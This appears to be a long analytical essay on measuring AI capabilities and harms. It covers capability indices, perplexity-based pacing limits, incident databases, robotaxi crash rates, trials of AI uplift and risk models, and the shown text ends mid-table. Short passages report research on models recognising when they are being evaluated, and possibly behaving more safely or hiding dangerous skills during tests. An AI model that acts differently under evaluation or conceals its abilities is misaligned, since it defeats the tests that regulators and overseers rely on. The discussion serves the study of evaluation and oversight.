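The index that Naam's comparison relied on is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Different models take different tests, and developers drop old tests once they become too easy, so a plain average would depend heavily on which tests each model happened to take. Epoch AI instead uses item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together:

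expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this puts models and benchmarks on the same scale and lets researchers score a model that has taken only some of the tests. Two models with no test in common can still be compared if other models link their tests.

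*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives index scores of 127 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 149 for its later model o3. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and *a* = 0.1, the formula predicts scores of 21% for GPT-4o and 71% for o3.

Only the difference between C and D matters, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale. Epoch fixed them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A model at 150 is therefore not 15% more capable than one at 130.

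Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 154, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4, in the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The interval extends further above the score than below it, probably because a strong model gets most questions right on most benchmarks, and its few errors give little information about how much harder a test it could handle. A year later, Epoch reported a record score of 174, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

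Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, meaning one on which a step of one unit always represents the same improvement. Without such a scale, claims like "progress is exponential" or "this model was a big leap" have no clear meaning. Epoch's formula partly answers this objection, because on any given benchmark, ten more points of capability score always multiply a model's odds of success by the same factor (about 2.7 if a is 0.1). But Lewis's point is about usefulness and danger, which need not rise in equal steps when the odds of passing tests do.

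If one model scores well above another, stretching or squeezing the scale will not reverse their order, but it can bend a straight trend, so findings about acceleration are more fragile than findings about rank. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October. Growth sped up on both scales, which are built differently, so the acceleration is probably real, but its size depends on the scale.

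### Whether a test measures the ability

A test can give precise scores that have little to do with the ability it is named after. Bean and colleagues found that about half of the benchmarks they reviewed set out to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without clearly defining it. In the four-level scheme of Wallach and colleagues, the developers of these benchmarks went straight from the background concept to the instrument. If two such tests of reasoning disagree, there is no clear definition for deciding which is wrong.

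The choice of definition also has political consequences. For example, a regulator that adopts a company's benchmark also adopts the company's definitions. Jacobs (2021) pointed out in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* that measurement involves deciding which systems count as fair and which people belong in which categories, and that these decisions are usually hidden.

An average score can also hide how unreliable a model is. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly on a single try. If evaluators ask each question ten times, in slightly altered versions, the model might answer only 80% of them correctly all ten times. Which measure to use depends on the decision. A safety agency asking whether a model could ever help an attacker should look at its best performance, because an attacker can try again. A hospital deciding whether to use the model needs to know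 how often the model fails.

Many models can also tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would have picked out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. A model that recognises a test might behave more safely than it would elsewhere, or hide a dangerous skill. This would bias the results systematically, so adding more questions would not reduce the error.

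### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that people who know how they are assessed start to pursue the measure instead of the goal behind it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) applies this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to AI. One of its examples is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and made the cars run cleaner during them. A developer could build an AI model that detects tests and behaves differently during them, but Gasser and colleagues think a model could learn to do this without anyone intending it.

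Developers usually respond to a worn-out benchmark by building a harder one. Gasser and colleagues consider this necessary but insufficient, because the new test will wear out too. They want institutions whose main job is to check whether the tests still work. These institutions would look for warning signs, including sudden jumps to near-perfect scores, top systems that all score about the same, test questions in training data, and scores that rise while real-world results don't. They would use several evaluators with different incentives, and several measures instead of one overall score, since a model can become safer and less transparent at the same time. Every major evaluation would have a sunset clause, so it would lapse unless someone showed it was still valid. Gasser and colleagues call this approach oversight as inquiry, as opposed to oversight as control.

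The sunset clause looks like the most useful of these ideas because it would require a benchmark's supporters to show that it still works, instead of leaving critics to prove that it doesn't, as happens now. The clause would also suit compute thresholds, since more capable models fall below them every year as training becomes more efficient.

A benchmark affects a model only if the developer trains the model on the questions or similar ones, or picks the version that scores best. Gasser and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that benchmarks directly shape what a model learns to optimise. A regulator can prevent some of these effects by keeping the questions secret and regularly writing new ones, so tests need not all become less useful at the same rate. Evaluators could measure this decline by comparing a model's scores on old questions and on new ones of equal difficulty.

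They also prefer procedural rules to numerical targets. One such rule would require regular reviews in which engineers, independent researchers and affected users ask who is being harmed and what would count as failure. But companies can game procedures too, by holding every review and changing nothing, and a legislature that wants to impose duties on only some developers needs a dividing line. It could set a numerical threshold that expires unless an independent body revalidates it, which would provide both a dividing line and regular review.

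### Pacing AI by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued for perplexity as a new measure for this sort of use, one that all developers could share (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). About a week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

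Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower values indicating better predictions. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to assign a probability to every possible next token. To test it, researchers record the probability p it gave to each token that actually came next. The average of −log p is the log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, and perplexity is e raised to that average. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

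Loss has kept falling steadily as models improved, whereas a benchmark stops being informative once models get everything right. Lorica notes that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete. It also reflects gains in efficiency, which a compute threshold misses. Tenobrus, a METR commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), doubted that loss was exactly the right metric but called it "directionally much better than just compute".

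Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on code from the company's codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. One possible explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and two years of accumulated improvements arrived together when it solved the problem. The timing fits this explanation, since the faster decline coincides with the model that OpenAI's president described in those terms.

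*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that the loss of OpenAI's models broke its trend while the ECI and METR's own index did not. To explain the difference, METR's researchers hypothesized that models vary in how much they gain from writing out many tokens before answering, which loss doesn't capture. Until someone explains the discrepancy, regulators cannot know how much extra capability a given fall in loss represents, which they need to know to decide where to set a limit.

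Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and praised loss as a research tool, but objected to using it as the basis for a limit because it misses important capabilities and is easy to game. Loss does not measure what models learn after pretraining, through reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the wait to find better ways to train.

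OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 provide the best evidence for Kaplan's first objection. The two models had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on the ECI, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit set just below GPT-4o's loss would have allowed o3.

A limit on pre-training perplexity would give companies a reason to make their models look less capable, whereas companies that game benchmarks usually want to look better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, and so assigns a probability of zero to any token containing one. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite, however capable it is otherwise. An auditor would notice the missing Z, but to detect subtler tricks, auditors would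 have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities that its developer had hidden.

Even if companies reported their figures honestly, the figures would be hard to compare, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 2,000, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. Their losses per token are 2.0 and 1.6, which correspond to perplexities of about 7.4 and 5.0. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this problem. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test set, though the third party would have to keep the text secret so that nobody trained on it.

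They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. Capabilities could then jump if the limit later failed or a company broke it. They still support the proposal, because delay gives more time for safety work and companies could improve a first standard later. Pachocki had also acknowledged that perplexity does not capture progress outside pretraining, and had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

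Using other measurements alongside perplexity answers the objection that perplexity is an incomplete measure, but only if limits on those measurements are binding too. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that companies could build a superhuman AI researcher from existing pretrained models through later training alone. If so, companies could comply with a limit on perplexity alone and still build the kind of system it was meant to prevent. A limit that applied as soon as a model crossed either a loss threshold or a capability threshold would be harder to get around, though it would also have the problems of the capability test.

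### Checking other people's results

Outsiders could check METR's horizons because METR had published enough data to rerun the analysis. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, want AI research to meet a stricter standard, which requires a different team to reach the same finding using a different method or different data. They argue that policymakers cannot currently tell solid results from noise, and that companies can exploit this confusion to influence regulation.

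One argument for doubting published AI findings rests mainly on evidence from other fields. When researchers repeated 100 psychology studies, only 36% produced a statistically significant result in the same direction. Other researchers found calculation errors in a 2010 economics paper on debt and growth that governments had cited to support spending cuts. The evidence about AI itself is thinner and doesn't show how many findings are wrong: publications in computing grew by 72% between 2019 and 2024, and many papers at a leading conference never mention GitHub, the site where researchers usually share code.

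Three proposed remedies are still sensible for capability tests. The first is preregistration, which means publishing the hypothesis and planned experiment before running it. Evaluators choose the prompts, the tools a model may use and the number of attempts it gets. If they make these choices after seeing the results, they can make almost any model look better or worse. The second is to use larger samples, which is much cheaper with models than with human volunteers. The third is to publish negative results. If ten teams test whether a model can do something and only the one that succeeded publishes, policymakers will think the model is more capable than it is.

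Commercial secrecy is a harder problem. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside evaluators with unusual access estimated how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they concluded that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the redactions and listed what was missing, but nobody outside can repeat the analysis.

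Outsiders can at least test the conclusion against public data. The blogger nostalgebraist split the ECI trend by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and found that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore be the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning, a year later, rather than a sign that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The public scores fit both explanations. The redacted evidence might distinguish them, but METR wrote that much of it was also open to several interpretations.

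## Counting harms and estimating causes

Capability tests measure what a model can do under test conditions. To find out how much harm AI systems cause in use, researchers mostly turn to incident databases, which collect published accounts of things going wrong. One of the best known, the AI Incident Database, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The count alone isn't enough to tell whether AI became more harmful.

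### How an event becomes an incident

Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public source to the AI Incident Database. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event in which an AI system helped to cause harm or came close to doing so. To judge causation, editors apply a "but-for" test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If the source describes only a general danger, they file it as an "issue". If the event is already in the database, they add the source to the existing record, as they do with a later lawsuit about the event, so the total counts events rather than articles.

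If a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, the event counts as a near harm, but it usually doesn't if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. The editors record allegations without judging whether they are true.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a second database, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which relies on software. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the software analyses about 1,000 AI-related news events a day. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. The monitor's coverage is very broad, and its roughly 17,000 entries include a warning by the head of an Australian bank that AI might lead to job losses.

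The software collects articles about an event for four days and is likely to count later ones as a new event, so a story that runs for months can count several times. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found 77 entries in a search of the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left three individual cases.

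### Why the count rises

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose that between 2024 and 2025 people used AI 30% more and the database recorded a 20% larger share of the harms. The count would have risen by 56% (1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56) even if each use was as safe as before. These growth rates are hypothetical. Nobody knows the real ones, and many other combinations fit the data equally well.

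The share of harms that gets recorded can rise or fall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI leads to more reports, while incidents that have become routine attract less coverage. The share also depends on what editors choose to look for. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and 15 of them concern Kosovo. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) explains that reports of manipulated election videos had prompted a search of the local press for older cases. A researcher who didn't know about that search might wrongly conclude that Kosovo, with fewer than two million people, produced a tenth of the world's AI incidents.

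Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the monthly count of incidents in the OECD's monitor reached 435 at the start of 2026. Yet the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This measure corrects for growing media interest, but it would also fall if newspapers printed more stories about AI companies' stock prices.

News-based counts of driverless-car incidents can be checked directly, because California requires companies that test the cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these reports with the driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation between the monthly figures was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It never rose above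 0.2, even after allowing for publication delays of up to six months.

Part of the mismatch is to be expected. The database never had more than four such incidents in a month, and numbers that small vary a lot by chance, which weakens any correlation. Many of the officially reported collisions were also probably too minor for a newspaper to cover. But a regulator who watched only the database would have missed most of the shifts in the collision record, including one in early 2020, when the pandemic probably changed how much companies tested.

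### The missing denominator

To turn a count of harms into a rate, a researcher has to divide it by the number of opportunities for harm. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that this number is unknown for most uses of AI. For example, nearly all of the largest American companies use software to screen job applicants, but no one tracks how many hiring decisions the software influences.

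Sometimes it isn't clear which denominator to use for a rate of harm. In a hospital, it could be every output of an AI system, every decision in which a clinician responded to an output, or every patient visit in which a system was running. Suppose a hospital records ten injuries linked to AI in a year with 100,000 outputs, 5,000 decisions and 1,000 visits. The injury rate is then 0.01%, 0.2% or 1%. Santoro points out that each choice also implies a view of who is responsible. A rate per output implies that the software is at fault, while a rate per decision implies that the clinician who acted on the output is also responsible.

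Mengesha and colleagues used public data to try to estimate how often chatbots responded badly to American users who sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this share to estimates of all chatbot use, which gave a denominator of about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate that 2.4 million responses were bad in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

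| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Bad responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Bad responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

On these figures, total harm rose while harm per conversation fell, so someone who saw only the total would draw the wrong conclusion about the models. Mengesha and colleagues assign a 59% probability to this pattern and 32% to the possibility that the data cannot support any classification.

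The finding depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of conversations by an assumed failure rate, which fell from 60% in 2024 to 8% by the end of 2025. The estimated improvement per conversation therefore comes directly from that assumed rate, averaged over each year. If other companies' chatbots improved less than OpenAI's, which is quite possible for the role-playing chatbots popular with teenagers, the true improvement was smaller than estimated.

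New reporting laws will improve incident counts more than the denominators needed to calculate rates, and the public may not see either. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act doesn't require the authorities to combine or publish the incident reports they receive. California's law and New York's forthcoming one require reports of only the most serious incidents.

### Crashes per mile

For driverless cars the denominator, miles driven, is easy to define and measure. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven over 270 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It estimates that its cars were involved in 841 fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 185 crashes for Waymo and 1,025 for human drivers, or roughly 0.7 and 3.8 per million miles.

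Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction. That implies about three such crashes instead of 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, accounting only for chance. The evidence on deaths is weaker still. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to cause only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would still have about a 5% chance of covering that distance without a death.

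Waymo also chooses what to compare itself with. According to the company, an earlier version of its safety page used human crash rates on surface streets, so it could not support conclusions about freeways. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). As of another earlier version, 45% of the collisions Waymo had reported involved a change in speed of less than one mile per hour. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot reliably compare these with human driving, presumably because people rarely report such minor collisions. Comparing only crashes with injuries or deployed airbags avoids most of this problem.

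In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. Waymo's analysis also found a reduction, and this agreement is the best reason to believe there is one. The sizes of the two reductions are not directly comparable, because the analyses cover different distances and may define crashes differently.

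The average combines very different results from different cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception to the good results. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, the whole study includes only about 64 Waymo crashes, so some of the variation could be due to chance. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, adds that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

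Both analyses estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had on the same roads. A city deciding whether to license robotaxis might instead need a comparison with how passengers would otherwise have travelled. If most would have taken a bus, moving them into cars could increase injuries even though Waymo's cars are safer than other cars.

### What would have happened otherwise

The causal effect of an AI system on a person is the difference between two outcomes, of which only one ever happens:

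effect = outcome with AI − outcome without AI

In AI governance, researchers call the effect "uplift" when the outcome is something people are trying to do. Researchers therefore compare groups, and the groups may differ for other reasons:

observed difference = causal effect + difference that would have existed anyway

Suppose doctors use an AI system only on their hardest cases, and 8% of those patients die, when 10% would have died without it. The system prevents two deaths per hundred patients. But only 5% of the other patients die, so comparing the two groups makes the system appear to add three deaths per hundred. That difference combines the system's effect with the five extra deaths per hundred that the hard cases would have had anyway (−2 + 5 = 3). A perfectly measured injury rate would not reveal this, as Santoro acknowledges in the discussion of hospitals. Research designs for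 estimating causes differ mainly in how they deal with the difference that would have existed between the groups anyway.

### Randomised trials

If a coin toss decides who gets to use AI, the groups differ beforehand only by chance, and the average difference between them shrinks towards zero as they get larger. METR randomized tasks rather than people in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer on those tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

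The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the experiment they still believed it had saved them about 20%. A survey would therefore have shown a time saving when AI had in fact slowed them down. This is a strong argument for running trials rather than asking users how much AI helps them.

METR randomised tasks instead of people, so it could compare each programmer with themselves, and differences in skill largely cancelled out. But the result came from 16 people working on large, familiar projects with the AI tools of early 2025, so it provides little evidence about beginners or later models.

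METR started a larger experiment in August 2025 and described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). The ten programmers who returned from the first study took about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result is statistically significant, and METR thinks both probably understate the benefit.

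The reason is that programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them unaided. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most. Random assignment could not correct for this, since METR could only randomise the tasks that people submitted. This kind of trial gets harder to run as AI tools become more useful, though the reluctance is itself weak evidence that programmers value the tools.

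Safety researchers run similar trials to find out whether AI could help untrained people do dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 novices, randomly assigned to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The researchers published their plan in advance, and the assessors did not know who had used AI. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

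These percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The difference is far too small to be evidence that AI lowered the success rate, but the trial doesn't show that AI had no effect either. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of nine percentage points to a rise of six, and a rise of six would almost double the success rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from the individual tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A risk model that uses such a result should include the whole range, because "no significant difference" is easily misread as no effect.

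### How many people a trial needs

The power of a study is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a trial that compares success rates p₁ and p₂ in two equal groups, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without AI and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 15%:

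n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680

The trial needs about 680 people in each group. To detect a rise to 12.5% instead, it needs about 2,500 in each, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the required sample. By the same formula, the biology trial had 80% power only if AI more than tripled the success rate, from 6.6% to about 22%.

Few organisations can put 1,360 novices through weeks of laboratory work. Others can measure easier intermediate steps at which more people succeed, as Hong and colleagues did, or score partial progress. Both approaches increase statistical power but weaken validity, since someone who gets better at individual steps may still fail to complete the whole sequence.

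### Comparing exposed and unexposed workers

No one can randomly assign AI to a country's labour market, so economists compare occupations that AI can largely perform with occupations that it can't. They usually calculate a difference in differences:

effect = change in exposed jobs − change in unexposed jobs

If hiring falls by 10% in jobs exposed to AI and by 8% in unexposed ones, the estimated effect of AI is a drop of two percentage points. This estimate is valid if hiring in the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. Researchers cannot prove that it would have, but they can make it plausible by showing that hiring in the two groups moved in parallel before AI arrived.

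Studies from 2026 seem to disagree about AI's effect on young workers. In the United States, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026).

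Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The American figure measures how many young people have jobs, and the French one measures how many get new permanent jobs. A fall in hiring takes years to show up in total employment. If a company with 1,000 employees normally hires 50 young people a year and cuts that by a fifth, its headcount after a year is 1% lower than it would have been. French employers also find it hard to dismiss permanent staff, so they probably adjust by hiring fewer people.

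In Canada, youth hiring also fell in the comparison group of jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a cause that affected young workers generally, such as a weak economy. The American gap is a relative figure, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of young people in exposed jobs lost their work because of AI. The gap would also widen if young people moved from exposed to unexposed jobs, because each move lowers the number in the first group and raises the number in the second.

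Timing is a problem for all of these studies because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during a sharp rise in interest rates that hit technology companies particularly hard after a hiring boom. In an earlier paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records to compare workers within the same company, which removes shocks that affect a whole company equally but not a fall in demand for programmers unrelated to AI. There is fairly good evidence that in the United States and France, young people in jobs exposed to AI have fared worse, but the evidence on how much of that AI caused is considerably weaker.

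### Laws decided by a few votes

Researchers can sometimes use an event whose outcome was nearly random instead of running a randomized experiment. A referendum that passes with 50.5% of the vote and one that fails with 49.5% probably had similar electorates, and rain on voting day could have reversed either result. A regression discontinuity design compares cases just above and just below such a cut-off.

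In *Persistence in Policy*, Zach Freitas-Groff used this method to estimate how long policies last, which matters to anyone choosing which laws to campaign for. The paper traces more than 800 policies that were put to close referendums in American states since 1900. Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. For example, if 30% of the policies that narrowly failed were in force after 20 years, perhaps because legislators adopted them later, then over 70% of those that narrowly passed would be.

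This would be very hard to establish without the close votes, because popular policies pass more often and last longer. A simple comparison of all passed and failed policies would mix the effect of passing with the effect of popularity. In *AI governance and strategy*, Barnard and Robertson cite the study as an example of the credible causal work that AI governance needs more of.

The estimate applies most directly to policies whose votes were nearly tied, and it comes from state policies in general rather than rules for a fast-changing technology. Freitas-Groff found similar persistence in legislation by Congress and in referendums abroad, which makes the finding more likely to apply to AI laws. Freitas-Groff favours the explanation that people stop paying attention to an issue after the vote. If the same happens with AI, a compute threshold could stay in force long after it had stopped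 identifying dangerous models.

### What AI laws have achieved

An AI law reduces harm only if it changes what companies do and that change makes people safer. The available studies mostly examine whether companies change what they do, or the law's side effects.

New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits of those tools. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit. The law gives employers much discretion over whether it applies to them, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it. They also could not tell whether the audits had made hiring fairer.

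In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered restrictions that led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about a month. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly code output of Italian programmers with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered, while Italians' use of tools for bypassing blocks rose. The estimate of this short-term loss of output is convincing because the ban was sudden and affected only one country. The study does not measure any benefit to privacy.

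Abraham and colleagues looked at harm by checking whether recorded deepfake incidents became rarer after various policies. Incidents fell significantly after TikTok introduced a policy in August 2020, but did not fall, or even rose, after the EU's AI Act and other broad government initiatives. They conclude that rules work when they reach a platform that controls distribution.

That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Recorded deepfake incidents were close to zero in 2020, so they could hardly have fallen, and a before-and-after comparison has no unaffected group from which to estimate what would have happened anyway. The data end in September 2025, before the EU's labelling rules for deepfakes were due to apply, so the lack of an effect by then is almost no evidence about whether those rules work.

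Barnard and Robertson knew of no statistical estimate of how much American federal regulation reduces accidents on average, even in older industries. They blame poor data and a lack of natural experiments. The difficulties are greater for AI. The EU's AI Act applies to all 27 member states, so none can serve as a comparison group. Countries without a law are affected too, because companies often follow the strictest rule everywhere. Most AI laws are also too recent to have had much effect, and companies may have changed their behaviour before the laws came into force.

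The effect of a law is harder to detect when the outcome is rare. If one deployment in a thousand causes a serious incident each year and a law halves that rate, the standard sample-size formula for comparing two groups gives about 47,000 deployments with the law and as many without it to detect the improvement. For catastrophes that involve only the most advanced models, researchers have a handful of developers to study. A law that requires companies to report incidents can also appear harmful because it raises the share of incidents that get recorded.

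Legislators could make some of these studies much easier. For example, a state could require audits of hiring software at a randomly chosen half of employers, then extend the rule to the rest two years later. Researchers could compare how the two groups treated applicants in the meantime. This approach would not work for rules meant to prevent a catastrophe, because catastrophes, unlike hiring decisions, are too rare to compare between groups.

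## Modelling risk step by step

Researchers build risk models to estimate harms that are too rare for such comparisons or that nobody has seen yet. They break a harm into steps, estimate each step and combine the estimates.

The simplest risk models have two factors. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies a model's failure rate on a safety test by how often the subject comes up in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, scored 0.978 on self-harm, so it failed about 2.2% of the time. The paper puts the subject's prevalence at 5 in 10,000, which gives a risk of about 1 in 100,000. A model that failed twice as often on a subject that came up a hundredth as often would look worse on the test but produce far fewer bad responses.

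This calculation treats every failure as equally bad, and most safety tests do the same. Of the 210 benchmarks the paper surveyed, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. A model of harm needs at least one more factor, the damage each failure does.

### Four factors and a simulation

A basic model of cybercrime has four factors:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × damage per success

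Suppose researchers studying one type of attack settle on middle values of 100 attackers, 20 attempts each per year, a 1% success rate and $500,000 of damage per success. That makes 2,000 attempts, 20 successes and $10 million of damage a year.

None of the four inputs is known precisely, so the researchers give each one a probability distribution instead of a single value. They often use a lognormal distribution, which suits positive quantities whose estimates could be off by a multiple. Under it, the true value is as likely to be more than three times the median as less than a third of it. Suppose the 90% interval for each input spans a factor of 10, so that the number of attackers, say, is probably between 32 and 320.

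The researchers then run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one random value for each factor from its distribution, multiplies the four values, records the result and starts again. One draw might be 150 attackers, 12 attempts, a 2% success rate and $300,000 per success, which comes to $10.8 million in damage. After 10,000 draws, the recorded results show how likely each level of damage is.

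With lognormal factors, the answer can also be worked out by hand. Let σ be the standard deviation of a factor's natural logarithm. A 90% interval is 3.29σ wide on the logarithmic scale, so for each factor

σ = ln(10) / 3.29 ≈ 0.70

If the factors are independent, their variances add:

σ of the product = √(4 × 0.70²) = 1.40

The 90% interval of the product therefore runs from $1 million to $100 million, a factor of e^(3.29 × 1.40), or about 100.

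Multiplying the four low ends together, and then the four high ends, would give a much wider range, from $100,000 to $1 billion. That range is too wide if the factors are independent, because all four would exceed the top of their ranges only about six times in a million. It is right if the factors move together completely, so that whenever one is high the others are equally high.

| | Independent factors | Factors that move together fully |
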